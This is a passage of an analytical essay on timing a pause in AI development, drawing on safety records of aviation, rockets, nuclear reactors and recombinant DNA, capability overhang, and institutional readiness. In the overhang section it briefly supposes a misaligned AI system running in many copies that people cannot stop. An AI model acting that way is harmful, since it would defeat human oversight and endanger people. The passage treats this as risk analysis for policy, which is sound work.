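Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death for every 350,000 airline passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024). The risk roughly halved every decade and fell 39-fold overall, which makes r about 7.7% a year. Airlines have not yet reached the irreducible level of risk that Barnett says people might expect, if one exists.

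Barnett and Reig Torra mainly wanted to measure the trend, not explain it, and their figures do not separate experience from time. Air traffic grew over the same decades, so a risk that depended only on the total number of past flights could also have fallen exponentially. Comparing countries is more informative, because they all had the same fifty years. In 2018–22 the risk was about 1 in 80 million in each of the two safer groups of countries, and 36.5 times as high in the rest of the world as in the safest group, so time alone was not enough. Barnett credits better technology, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. He suggests that countries with worse records could catch up faster by applying lessons from elsewhere.

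The measure covers only accidents and deliberate attacks, so it leaves out the new danger of Covid-19. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate separately that Covid-19 infections spread on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, while flying kept getting safer by the usual measure.

### Rockets

Rockets fail far more often than aircraft. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* counts 4,517 successful orbital launches and 419 failures, enough for researchers to compare the effects of past failures and past successes. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) estimated how an organisation's chance of failure depends on its numbers of past failures and successes. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again,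 while successes brought no similar gain. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates continued, more than half of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, compared with less than 1% of the knowledge from a success.

However, the method can produce this result even when nobody has learned anything. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure. In their example, which contained six failures, the usual regression implied that each past failure lowered the chance of another by about three percentage points, three times the true risk.

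Sorting the attempts by how many failures came before them shows why. Each group except the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because that failure puts the next attempt into a new group. Within a group, the failure always comes after the largest number of successes, so successes appear to make failure more likely. The overall failure rate does not rise, so the regression offsets this apparent effect by making past failures appear protective. The standard significance test should also give a false positive only 5% of the time in random data, but with this method it does so about half the time.

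Bennett and Snyder say Madsen and Desai's paper uses this approach, but they did not rerun its analysis, and additional variables can reduce or remove the problem. When they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found little sign that surgeons learned from failures. Learning from failure may still occur in rocketry, but Madsen and Desai's result is weak evidence for it because random data can produce a similar result.

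American launches also show little general improvement over time. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) examined 795 orbital flights from 1980 to 2015. In 52 of them, a fault in the launch vehicle damaged the payload or kept it from reaching its orbit as planned. About half of the faults came from mistakes in work such as manufacturing, assembly and repair, and about a third came from design flaws. Both kinds occurred at a fairly constant rate over the 36 years. Go and colleagues think this is probably because engineers kept changing the rockets, so later flights tested different machines. The record of one design may therefore be of little use in predicting the reliability of the next. Weather-related failures did stop after 1996, probably because launch rules became stricter and forecasts improved.

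The largest rockets in the 51-year count, the American Saturn V and the Soviet N-1, had almost no flight record to learn from. The Saturn V failed once in 13 launches, and the N-1 failed in all four. American engineers fired each Saturn V first stage on a test stand before its flight, but the Soviet programme never fired the N-1's complete 30-engine first stage before launch. The programmes also differed in other ways, including funding. Still, the Saturn V probably had the better record in good part because engineers found and corrected failures on the ground.

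### Reactors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Learning by Accident?* (1996), David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell asked whether other American reactors became safer afterwards. They followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and measured the risk of an *unplanned outage*, a shutdown that usually follows an equipment failure or an operator's mistake. More than 70% of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown of the reactor, which strains the plant and gives its safety systems another chance to fail.

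After adjusting for each plant's recent maintenance and the early problems of new plants, David and colleagues found that the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91 than in the years before 1980. Between the midpoints of successive periods, the risk fell by about 4.5% a year at first and then by about 7.5% a year.

David and colleagues use this timing to separate the effect of the reforms from that of ordinary experience. Plants normally improve quickly when they are new and much more slowly after about ten years, but these plants improved faster as they entered their second decade, when the inspections and training introduced after the accident were taking effect. American utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The largest improvements also came at the plants with the worst records, where regulators had most reason to press for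 change. David and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the reforms caused the improvement. The reforms covered the whole American industry, so there were no unaffected plants for comparison.

Unplanned outages are also an imperfect sign of danger. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the site's other reactor had the lowest outage risk of the 47 plants. It had the same cooling-system valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent outages.

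Core melts are a more direct measure, but there have been very few. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) counts ten such accidents between 1959 and 2011, treating the three melted cores at Fukushima as one. That is about one per 1,450 years of reactor operation, whereas an industry estimate for American reactors was one per 50,000 years. Five of the ten happened before 1970, when the world had few reactors and some were experimental.

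Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four statistical models to these events. The table shows their results converted into the average time between core melts for a world with 433 reactors.

| Model | Time between core melts, estimated before Fukushima | Estimated after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Constant risk, combined with an earlier engineering estimate | 5.7 years | 5.3 years |
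| Risk that falls steadily with the calendar year | 238 years | 72 years |
| Risk that changes over time, with recent years counting more | 52 years | 1.2 years |

The steady trend implies a statistically significant fall in risk of about 11% a year. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used the calendar year as a proxy for better technology, stricter regulation and everything else that changed, so the model cannot isolate the effect of experience. They prefer the last model because their test rejected the assumption that core melts in different years are independent. But core melts have never been nearly as frequent as one every 1.2 years, and the paper's abstract gives the increase after Fukushima as tenfold, while its results give a 44-fold rise. After half a century of nuclear power, the estimates still differ by a factor of 60, depending on the model.

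A larger set of accidents shows a clearer but less reassuring trend. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and analyses those that cost at least $20 million. The number of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped further around the time of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and then stayed roughly stable at two or three a year for every thousand reactors.

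After about 1980, the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, possibly in part because operators reported more small accidents, but the most expensive accidents became more extreme. On the distribution that Wheatley and colleagues fitted, about one in 45 of these accidents above the $20 million threshold costs at least $20 billion. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage in their data. They raise the possibility that better safety systems prevent small accidents but lead to occasional larger ones. Even if that isn't true here, the number of accidents can fall while the expected damage stays the same or rises.

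### Boiler codes and the Asilomar rules

Steam boilers are an older example of safety rules that followed accidents. By the 1830s, boiler explosions on American steamboats were killing so many people that the federal government paid for experiments to find out why boilers burst. Congress passed a weak steamboat law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required inspectors to test boilers under pressure. Even so, boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, and more than a thousand people died. One of the boilers had recently been patched. In 1905, a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The state then wrote rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted a national code in 1915.

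Early figures are too patchy to give an accident rate like the one for airlines. Better steel also arrived during the same period as the codes, so it is hard to tell how much each improved safety. But society clearly had, and needed, many decades of explosions to learn from.

Genetic engineers wrote safety rules before their work had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory,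 and ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

The agency began to relax these rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then, researchers had directly tested whether the fear was justified by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

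No outbreak followed, but the rules may have prevented one, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous. It is hard to tell which from the years of strict rules. Suppose a biologist in 1975 thought it equally likely that these experiments were harmless or that each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting an outbreak, which strict precautions would cut to one in a million. After 10,000 experiments under strict precautions and no outbreak, the biologist should still put the chance that the work is dangerous at almost 50%. If 10,000 more under relaxed precautions also caused no outbreak, that estimate should drop to about 27%, and after 50,000 under relaxed precautions, to less than 1%.

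Biologists have since done enormous numbers of such experiments with light precautions, and no known epidemic has resulted, so the danger of ordinary experiments was very probably overestimated. This evidence does not cover experiments that stayed under strict control, such as work with genes for the deadliest toxins.

The pause may still have been justified. It delayed some kinds of research by a few years and gave biologists time to design weakened bacteria and run tests. They could then lift the rules in stages and watch for harm, because a mistake with one class of experiment would probably have caused an outbreak that people could survive and respond to.

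### What learning by doing requires

The records make a constant rate of risk reduction look plausible. Airline deaths per boarding fell by nearly 8% a year, and core melts fell by about 11% a year on the steady-trend model, close to the 10% in Binder's example. But these declines happened while people were already using the technologies and correcting what went wrong, so they are not evidence that risk falls at 10% a year while people prepare for a technology they have not yet used.

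Experience makes a technology safer only if people survive its failures, notice them and find out why they happened. The failures also have to be frequent enough to reveal a trend, and the machines similar enough that lessons from one apply to others.

People can learn from accidents that happen to others. None of the 47 plants that David and colleagues studied was the one that melted down in 1979, but their operators could still change their training in response. Investigation turns an accident into specific corrections, and Wheatley and colleagues list several from nuclear power. A loss of control in an experimental reactor in Idaho led to a rule that a reactor's power must tend to fall by itself when it rises too far. The Windscale fire of 1957 in Britain helped to establish the principle of several barriers against a release of radiation. In response to Fukushima, designers are moving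 towards reactors that can stay cool for long periods without mains power.

Secrecy limits how far such lessons spread. The Space Review describes a policy under which investigators of space launch failures usually printed no more than about a dozen copies of their final report.

The number of failures matters too, because a few good years may be luck. Distinguishing a real halving of the accident rate from chance takes roughly 24 accidents in one period and 12 in the next of equal length. Rocketry and early aviation had many more accidents than that, but nuclear power had only ten core melts in half a century, which is one reason the four models disagree so much.

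### One attempt

A transition that could end in irreversible catastrophe meets few of these conditions. If it fails, there may be nobody left to investigate, and there is no second attempt in which to apply the lesson. So any experience that makes the transition safer has to come from other sources.

Near misses are one possible substitute for data on catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent safeguards fail at once, and each fails in one trial out of a hundred. All three will fail in one trial in a million, but exactly two will fail, causing a near miss, about 300 times as often. Long before a catastrophe happens, engineers can count these near misses to estimate how well the safeguards work.

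The estimate depends on the three safeguards failing independently. If one hidden cause defeats all three in one trial out of 10,000, a catastrophe becomes about a hundred times as likely, while the number of near misses hardly changes. The valve flaw at Three Mile Island was a milder example of a danger that did not show up in the usual warning signs.

Learning from experience also requires treating near misses as failures, which people often don't do. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation came off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. The next year foam struck the Columbia, and the damage led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. A commission then recommended 29 changes. According to strategy+business, Madsen and Desai found that launch organisations generally learned little from small failures and near misses. The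 nuclear industry may have done better. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes minor reactor incidents that got much less attention than the famous accidents but in some cases taught the industry a great deal.

Weaker versions of the technology can also fail safely, like the rocket stages on test stands and the disabled bacteria after Asilomar. Testing them lowers the risk more when they share more of the full version's faults. Suppose the transition's risk is 50%, and 80% of that risk comes from faults that also appear in weaker systems. If researchers find and correct all of those faults, the risk falls to 10%. More tests on the same weak systems will not lower it further, so 10% is the floor until a version closer to the full technology exists.

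This would explain Bostrom's windfall, but experience with a weaker version of a technology can also mislead. The designers of Castle Bravo had results from earlier hydrogen-bomb tests and still greatly underestimated its yield.

If weaker systems share most of the dangerous faults of stronger ones, developers have reason to build the weaker systems early, test them thoroughly and delay only the final step. Building them gives less protection if they share few of those faults, and preparation then has to rely more on theory, which has no comparable safety record.

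### Accidents that leave no record

All these studies cover technologies whose accidents left survivors to record them, so Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the collider argument applies here too. Anyone alive to study the record would find that no technology had yet ended the world, whether the past risks were negligible or large.

A more ordinary selection effect also makes learning by doing look better than it is. If people judge a technology too dangerous, they may abandon it, and its safety record ends before it can improve. Hydrogen-filled passenger airships disappeared after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and the Soviet Union cancelled the N-1 rocket after its fourth failure. The airliners and rockets with fifty years of statistics are therefore the ones people thought worth repairing.

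When advance preparation works completely, there are no accidents to study, and the danger looks as though it was never real. Statistical methods that need many failures therefore cannot detect its benefit. Long safety records show that learning from accidents can work, but not that it works better than preparing beforehand.

Survivors can still learn something from serious disasters that fell short of extinction. In the distribution that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to nuclear accidents, damage ten times as great is only about 3.5 times as rare. If technological disasters in general followed a similar pattern, a substantial risk of extinction would come with many more disasters that killed a tenth or a hundredth of humanity, and people would remember those. Their absence is some evidence that past technologies carried little risk of extinction. It is much weaker evidence about dangers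 with no intermediate outcomes, such as the ignition of the atmosphere that bomb designers considered in the 1940s, or a superintelligence that either remains under control or does not.

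## Capability that accumulates during a delay

Preparation makes a transition safer, but a delay can make it more dangerous if the technology's components keep improving while nobody combines them. A *capability overhang* is a stock of unused inputs, such as chips or algorithms, that builds up during a delay and allows a sudden advance when the delay ends. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman defines it as how much leading AI companies could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wished and the rules allowed it. He suggests measuring it in factors of ten of *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

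### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates the debate about pausing AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument that computers as powerful as the human brain would soon be cheap and that human-level AI would follow within a few decades. Sandberg summarised their reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the harder part, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for extra copies, so further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the harder part, hardware will keep improving after it is powerful enough for human-level AI, and the makers will be able to run many copies, or very fast ones, as soon as they find the right program.

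Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and a human-level AI program arrives twenty years after the hardware to run it was ready. The money that would have run one copy at the start of that period would run about a thousand by the end. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the transition would probably be gradual if the program arrived early and sudden if it arrived late. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that hardware might by then run such programs far faster than human thought. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this a hardware overhang and treats it as one reason AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it.

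In these early versions, the delay comes from the difficulty of the problem. The debate about pausing applies the same reasoning to a deliberate delay. AI currently looks closer to Sandberg's hardware-limited case. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes how, in March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. If chips are that scarce, little hardware is idle, and a large overhang would have to build up during the pause itself.

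### Faster, in more copies, or in more hands

An overhang can make the final advance faster, which leaves less time to study the systems that come just before the dangerous one. Suppose companies would normally spend two years on that last stage, and a three-year pause lets them get through it in six months. Researchers gain three years with today's systems and lose eighteen months with more advanced ones. If safety work reduces risk twice as fast in the last stage as it does today, the gain and the loss cancel out. If it works ten times as fast, a three-year pause lowers the risk only if it shortens the last stage by less than about four months. (The public also has less time to get used to weaker systems.)

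A forum post, *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, points out that many of those who worry about overhangs expect the last stage to be short even without a pause, so a pause could not shorten it by much. If the stage would have taken a year and takes nine months after the pause, researchers lose only three months. The post also argues that companies are unlikely to use up a large overhang within months, because much of the work has to happen in sequence.

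A second danger is that a misaligned system could run in many copies at once. A reader of AI Impacts estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 chips, whereas running it takes about eight. On those figures, the chips that trained the model could run about 1,250 copies of it. According to another comment there, people used to call this gap an overhang. The gap exists even without a pause, but if chips pile up during a delay, a misaligned system can run in even more copies from its first day, and people have less chance of stopping it.

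Cheaper inputs also let more groups build the technology. McAleese expects that only a few rich companies or governments will be able to build the first superintelligence, but that more and more groups could afford to as hardware improves. Small groups may have no safety team, inspectors may not notice them, and a race between many builders is harder to restrain. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, by which point nobody can govern it. If each builder independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten builders have about a 40% chance of causing at least one. The number of builders matters less if McAleese is right that the first aligned superintelligence could protect the world from later ones.

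More speed and more copies endanger people only if the transition takes place, so they raise p(T). Wider access also makes waiting more dangerous, because somebody may build the system in defiance of a ban. A government can't avoid that danger by never making the transition itself.

### A risk curve that turns upward

Suppose preparation reduces a 40% risk by an exponential rate of 20% a year, while the overhang adds two percentage points of risk for every year of delay:

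p = 0.4e^(−0.2T) + 0.02T.

At first, preparation removes risk at eight points a year and the overhang adds two. The total falls until preparation is also down to two points a year, which happens after 6.9 years, at a risk of about 24%. It then rises, and after about twenty years it is back at 40%. (The formula makes sense only for the first few decades, since it eventually gives risks above 100%.)

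There is now a best date even without a background hazard, because the risk rises after 6.9 years. With a background hazard of 1% a year and u = 0, the best date is earlier, at about 5.3 years. The table compares this curve with the same curve without the overhang term.

| Background hazard, λ | Best wait without overhang | Best wait with overhang | Risk left with overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no best date | 6.9 years | 24% |
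| 0.0001% | 56 years | 6.9 years | 24% |
| 0.1% | 22 years | 6.7 years | 24% |
| 1% | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | 24% |
| 2.5% | 6.4 years | 3.7 years | 27% |

The overhang makes the best date much less sensitive to the hazard. Someone who counts only natural threats to humanity should wait fifty years longer than someone with the average person's risk of death if there is no overhang, but only about three years longer if there is one. People who disagree about whether future generations count may therefore still agree on a date if they expect a strong overhang.

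The lowest risk on this curve is 24%, and as with a risk floor of 24%, the transition is not worth making at any date if u is above 0.76. Unlike a floor, this minimum is temporary, and a government that misses it cannot get back to it by preparing longer.

How much a late start raises the risk depends on whether the overhang keeps growing. If its contribution to the risk is 0.2(1 − e^(−0.1T)) instead of 0.02T, it still grows at first by two percentage points a year but levels off at twenty. The total risk then reaches its lowest point, 17.5%, after about fourteen years and never climbs above 20% afterwards, so waiting too long adds at most two and a half points. It would be hard to tell from early observations which case applies.

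### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a steady trend paused because of an outside cause, then rapid growth brought the technology back towards the trend because the inputs had improved during the pause. The graphs came from a database of 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and from 21 case studies of possible sudden advances.

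The land speed record came closest to showing an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get these engines, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Fibre-optic cables showed a clearer pause and recovery, but progress paused because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once, not because of an outside interruption. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and people drank less after the ban than before it, so a sudden fall in production costs seems unlikely.

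A reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* on the forum LessWrong suggested the American navy as an example. A treaty restricted battleships between the wars while aircraft kept improving, and by this reader's count the country's strength in aircraft carriers then grew eightfold during the Second World War. Another reader replied that the navy expanded because of the war, not because the treaty had ended. The post's author looked into the case and found no data on naval tonnage accurate to within a factor of two.

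The search is some evidence against expecting a full recovery by default. It is weak evidence about AI, because the only real tests are technologies with an outside pause that later ended completely, and there were very few of those. A commenter on AI Impacts adds that research on the technology itself is often the main obstacle, whereas for AI it might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record fits this objection, because racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved whether or not anyone was trying to break the record.

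### How fast the inputs are growing

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training compute for the most powerful models grows about fourfold a year. Part of this growth comes from higher spending, which may not continue. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts slower growth, because larger projects take longer to complete and investors will want to see returns before committing hundreds of billions of dollars.

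Better methods also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute where Soares works, cites an earlier study that found a threefold reduction each year up to 2023. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which also counts improvements made after the initial training, finds a 16-fold to 60-fold reduction each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the yearly reduction is several-fold and perhaps tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

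MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, which means matching a level that a leading model has already reached, so it bears most directly on how many groups could build a system that someone else already has. A rival with one hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years to match today's leading model at the threefold rate, 20 months at the 16-fold rate and 13 or 14 months at the 60-fold rate. At the fastest rate, the rival would catch up before the end of the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in Bostrom's model once a system is finished. This may overstate the danger, because followers can learn from models that leaders release, and they would have less to copy from a system kept in the laboratory.

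If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, the two together grow 12-fold a year, or about 1,700-fold over a three-year pause. In the comments on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, one reader calculated 32,000-fold by assuming better chips (64-fold), better algorithms (64-fold) and a greater willingness to spend (eightfold). Both figures describe growth that would have fed into AI during those three years anyway, and the pause only stores it up for later.

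### Whether a pause would slow the inputs too

Both calculations assume that the inputs grow as fast during a pause as before it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that AI companies pay for much of that growth. If they could not train larger models, they would buy fewer chips, chip makers would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. The paper treats the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers were cautious even during a boom. If a three-year pause halved both growth rates (on a logarithmic scale), it would leave a 42-fold overhang instead of a 1,700-fold one.

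AI Impacts adds that even a temporary ban can dispel the hype that brings money and talent to a new technology, because people will suspect that the ban may last. Investors might return quickly once it ended, but recruiting skilled staff who had left would take longer. Governments also seldom lift restrictions completely. Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argues that companies learn from each model they train, so a very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research, and a pause interrupts all of this.

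Progress in algorithms may also depend on large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes work by a University of Chicago team that reviewed past advances and ran small tests. The team found that the largest improvements had needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. If so, a limit on compute would also slow progress in algorithms, though people could still make smaller improvements.

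The strength of this reply depends on the kind of pause. A long, general halt to AI would probably slow the inputs a great deal, but a short cap on the largest training runs probably would not. Readers of the forum post objected that chips also run existing models and video games, that existing commitments would sustain investment in hardware research for a few years, and that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs. One of them thought such a cap would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. The shortage in 2026 supports these readers, since much of the demand for chips now comes from people using existing models and would continue under a cap on training.

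### Following the same path with less compute

The growth of compute during a delay can also make development safer. In Gan's model of the last stage of AI development, a company at full speed spends half its compute on making its systems more capable. If its total compute quadruples during a year's pause, one eighth of the new total equals half the old one. The company can then follow the original path a year late, using one eighth of its compute at each stage instead of one half. This frees three eighths of its compute for safety research or for customers.

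Gan calls the resulting policy *learn-then-replay*. In one version, the company gives all of its compute to safety research for twelve months. It then repeats the original eighteen months of development with one eighth of its compute and keeps the rest on safety. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the main scenario at full speed. Customers get no service for thirty months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, the smallest loss to customers within his limits on risk and delay is 4.1%, with a learning period of 7.5 months.

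A company that goes back to spending half of its compute on capability will instead use the overhang to develop systems faster. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace at every level of capability. The eighteen months of development then shrink to about eleven, and the final system arrives only five months later than it would have without the year-long pause. The company's researchers also have nearly seven months less to work with the advanced systems.

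Which of these happens depends on whether anyone controls how the company divides its compute after the pause. A close competitor would give the company a strong reason to choose speed. Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. If compute only doubled during the year, the company would need a quarter of it to follow the original path. An objector who expects a pause to slow chip production should therefore expect less danger from the overhang, but also less spare compute for safety.

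### Pausing deployment, training or hardware

If a government stops only *deployment*, meaning the release of models to users, companies can keep training more capable ones. The overhang then consists largely of finished systems, and their release may be sudden for the public but not for the developers. Safety researchers can study these systems in the meantime if the companies give them access.

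A cap on *training* delays dangerous systems, but chips and smaller improvements in method continue to accumulate. Much then depends on how the cap ends. If available compute grows fourfold a year, then after three years companies could train with 64 times as much as before. If the government lifts the cap all at once, they can try to use all of that compute immediately. If it instead raises the cap fourfold every six months, they need eighteen months to reach the same level, although they can use any better algorithms immediately. Stein-Perlman advises anyone proposing a cap to think about what comes after it, and suggests either raising it gradually or requiring safety tests for each large training run.

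Limits on hardware would address the main source of the overhang. McAleese favours slower hardware progress in principle because it delays the first superintelligence while keeping the number of possible builders small. One reader of the forum post also argued that companies would take longer to make up for a five-year delay in opening a chip factory than for lost time in software. But algorithms would keep improving on existing chips, and manufacturers have strong reasons to resist such limits. McAleese thinks it would be more feasible to let hardware improve and give only trustworthy organisations access to large amounts of it. Fewer organisations would then have the technology, but they could still advance very quickly when the pause ended.

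## How institutions become ready

How fast companies can advance after a pause depends partly on whether anyone can stop them. *Readiness* is how well institutions and the public can notice a danger, decide what to do about it and respond in time. A delay gives them more time to prepare, but a government can let ten years pass without becoming any readier.

### A second input to the curve

Let s(T) be the risk after T years of technical research if institutions do nothing useful. Let R be their readiness, from 0 to 1, and a the share of failures that fully ready institutions would stop before they became catastrophic. Then

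p = s(T)(1 − aR).

Suppose s starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, and a is three quarters, so full readiness divides the risk by four. That is the same reduction as about fourteen more years of research would bring. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and u = 0, the best wait is 39 years if institutions are never ready and 25 years if they are ready from the start. If readiness starts at zero and the gap to full readiness closes at 10% a year, the best wait is 28 years. In that case the risk at first falls by almost nine percentage points a year, compared with five if institutions never improve, because each year brings better institutions as well as better research.

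This last case assumes that readiness grows simply because time passes. But readiness may depend on what people can see of the technology, in which case a delay that keeps it out of sight would add little readiness.

### Knowledge and control

In 1980 David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, people can change a new technology easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

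In a simple model of readiness, the share of a technology's harms that people can foresee rises steadily from zero to one as the technology spreads, while the share they can still afford to prevent falls steadily from one to zero. If the two are independent, the share that people can both foresee and prevent is their product, which peaks at a quarter when the technology is halfway through its spread. Both shares depend on how far the technology has spread, not on how much time has passed. A delay that freezes the technology therefore changes neither share, and a delay in which companies keep building and lobbying while outsiders learn nothing reduces readiness.

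Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work. He did not think control was hopeless, and he advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose faults they can correct cheaply. Nobody can correct an irreversible transition afterwards, so this advice applies only to the steps that lead up to it.

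The dilemma has also been less severe in practice than its strongest version implies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of regulation, industrial countries managed the risks well when a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, such as air pollution, or when a small number of expert organisations ran the dangerous facilities, as in nuclear power. Regulators often acted late and then caught up, but this works only if the damage stays reversible in the meantime. They had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm and with broad, loosely defined capabilities.

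Advanced AI has both of these difficulties. But only a few companies train the most powerful models, so regulators could in principle watch them as closely as they watch nuclear reactors.

### Smoke without an alarm

People may fail to act even on a danger that everyone can see. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it.

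In Yudkowsky's interpretation, the students were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure whether there was a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but everyone hears it and knows the others have too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky argues that no such alarm will sound for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything humans can), because people will be able to dispute every sign of it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, much of what people learned was that chess was easier than they had thought. Insiders misjudge the signs too. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that those who will not act under this uncertainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

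One reader replied that people obey fire alarms largely because they have practised since childhood. Governments could similarly agree in advance which test result or incident would trigger which action, and then rehearse those actions. Drills do not require a more dangerous system, so they are one way for governments to become more prepared during a quiet delay.

Yudkowsky's argument is about recognising that the technology is near. After an accident gives clear evidence that current systems are dangerous, people may still disagree about when stronger ones will arrive.

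### From a warning to working capacity

A visible warning leads to a working response only after several steps, taken in order. Somebody first has to notice and understand the new capability or incident. Officials and voters then have to pay attention, and someone with authority has to choose a response. If the response is a binding rule, a legislature must usually pass a law, and an agency must hire staff and learn to carry out inspections.

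*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar cycle in which society identifies risks, chooses responses and carries them out. The paper uses *adaptation* to mean reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, companies can train their staff to spot them and limit who has access to sensitive files. The response may be slow even when a danger is well understood. The paper notes that measures against smoking came decades after its effects were widely known.

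Suppose a government takes one month to notice a warning, six to make a decision, twelve to pass a law and another eighteen to set up a working agency, for a total of 37 months. If the first convincing warning comes two years before the transition, the agency will be ready thirteen months too late. Delaying the transition by thirteen months after the warning would give the agency enough time, but even a ten-year delay before the warning would not help, because the warning would still come two years before the transition. If progress were twice as fast, the warning would come only one year ahead, and the delay would have to last 25 months. A capability overhang does similar harm because it shortens the last stage of development.

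Bernardi and colleagues recommend *staged release*, in which a company gradually makes a system available to more people. This lets outsiders see what the system can do while the company can still withdraw it, and gives them more time to respond.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She would use it, for example, to improve security at power companies and stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by briefly delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. On the earlier estimates of catch-up progress, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need one to four years to match the leader's model, so a 37-month response might or might not be finished before the buffer ends.

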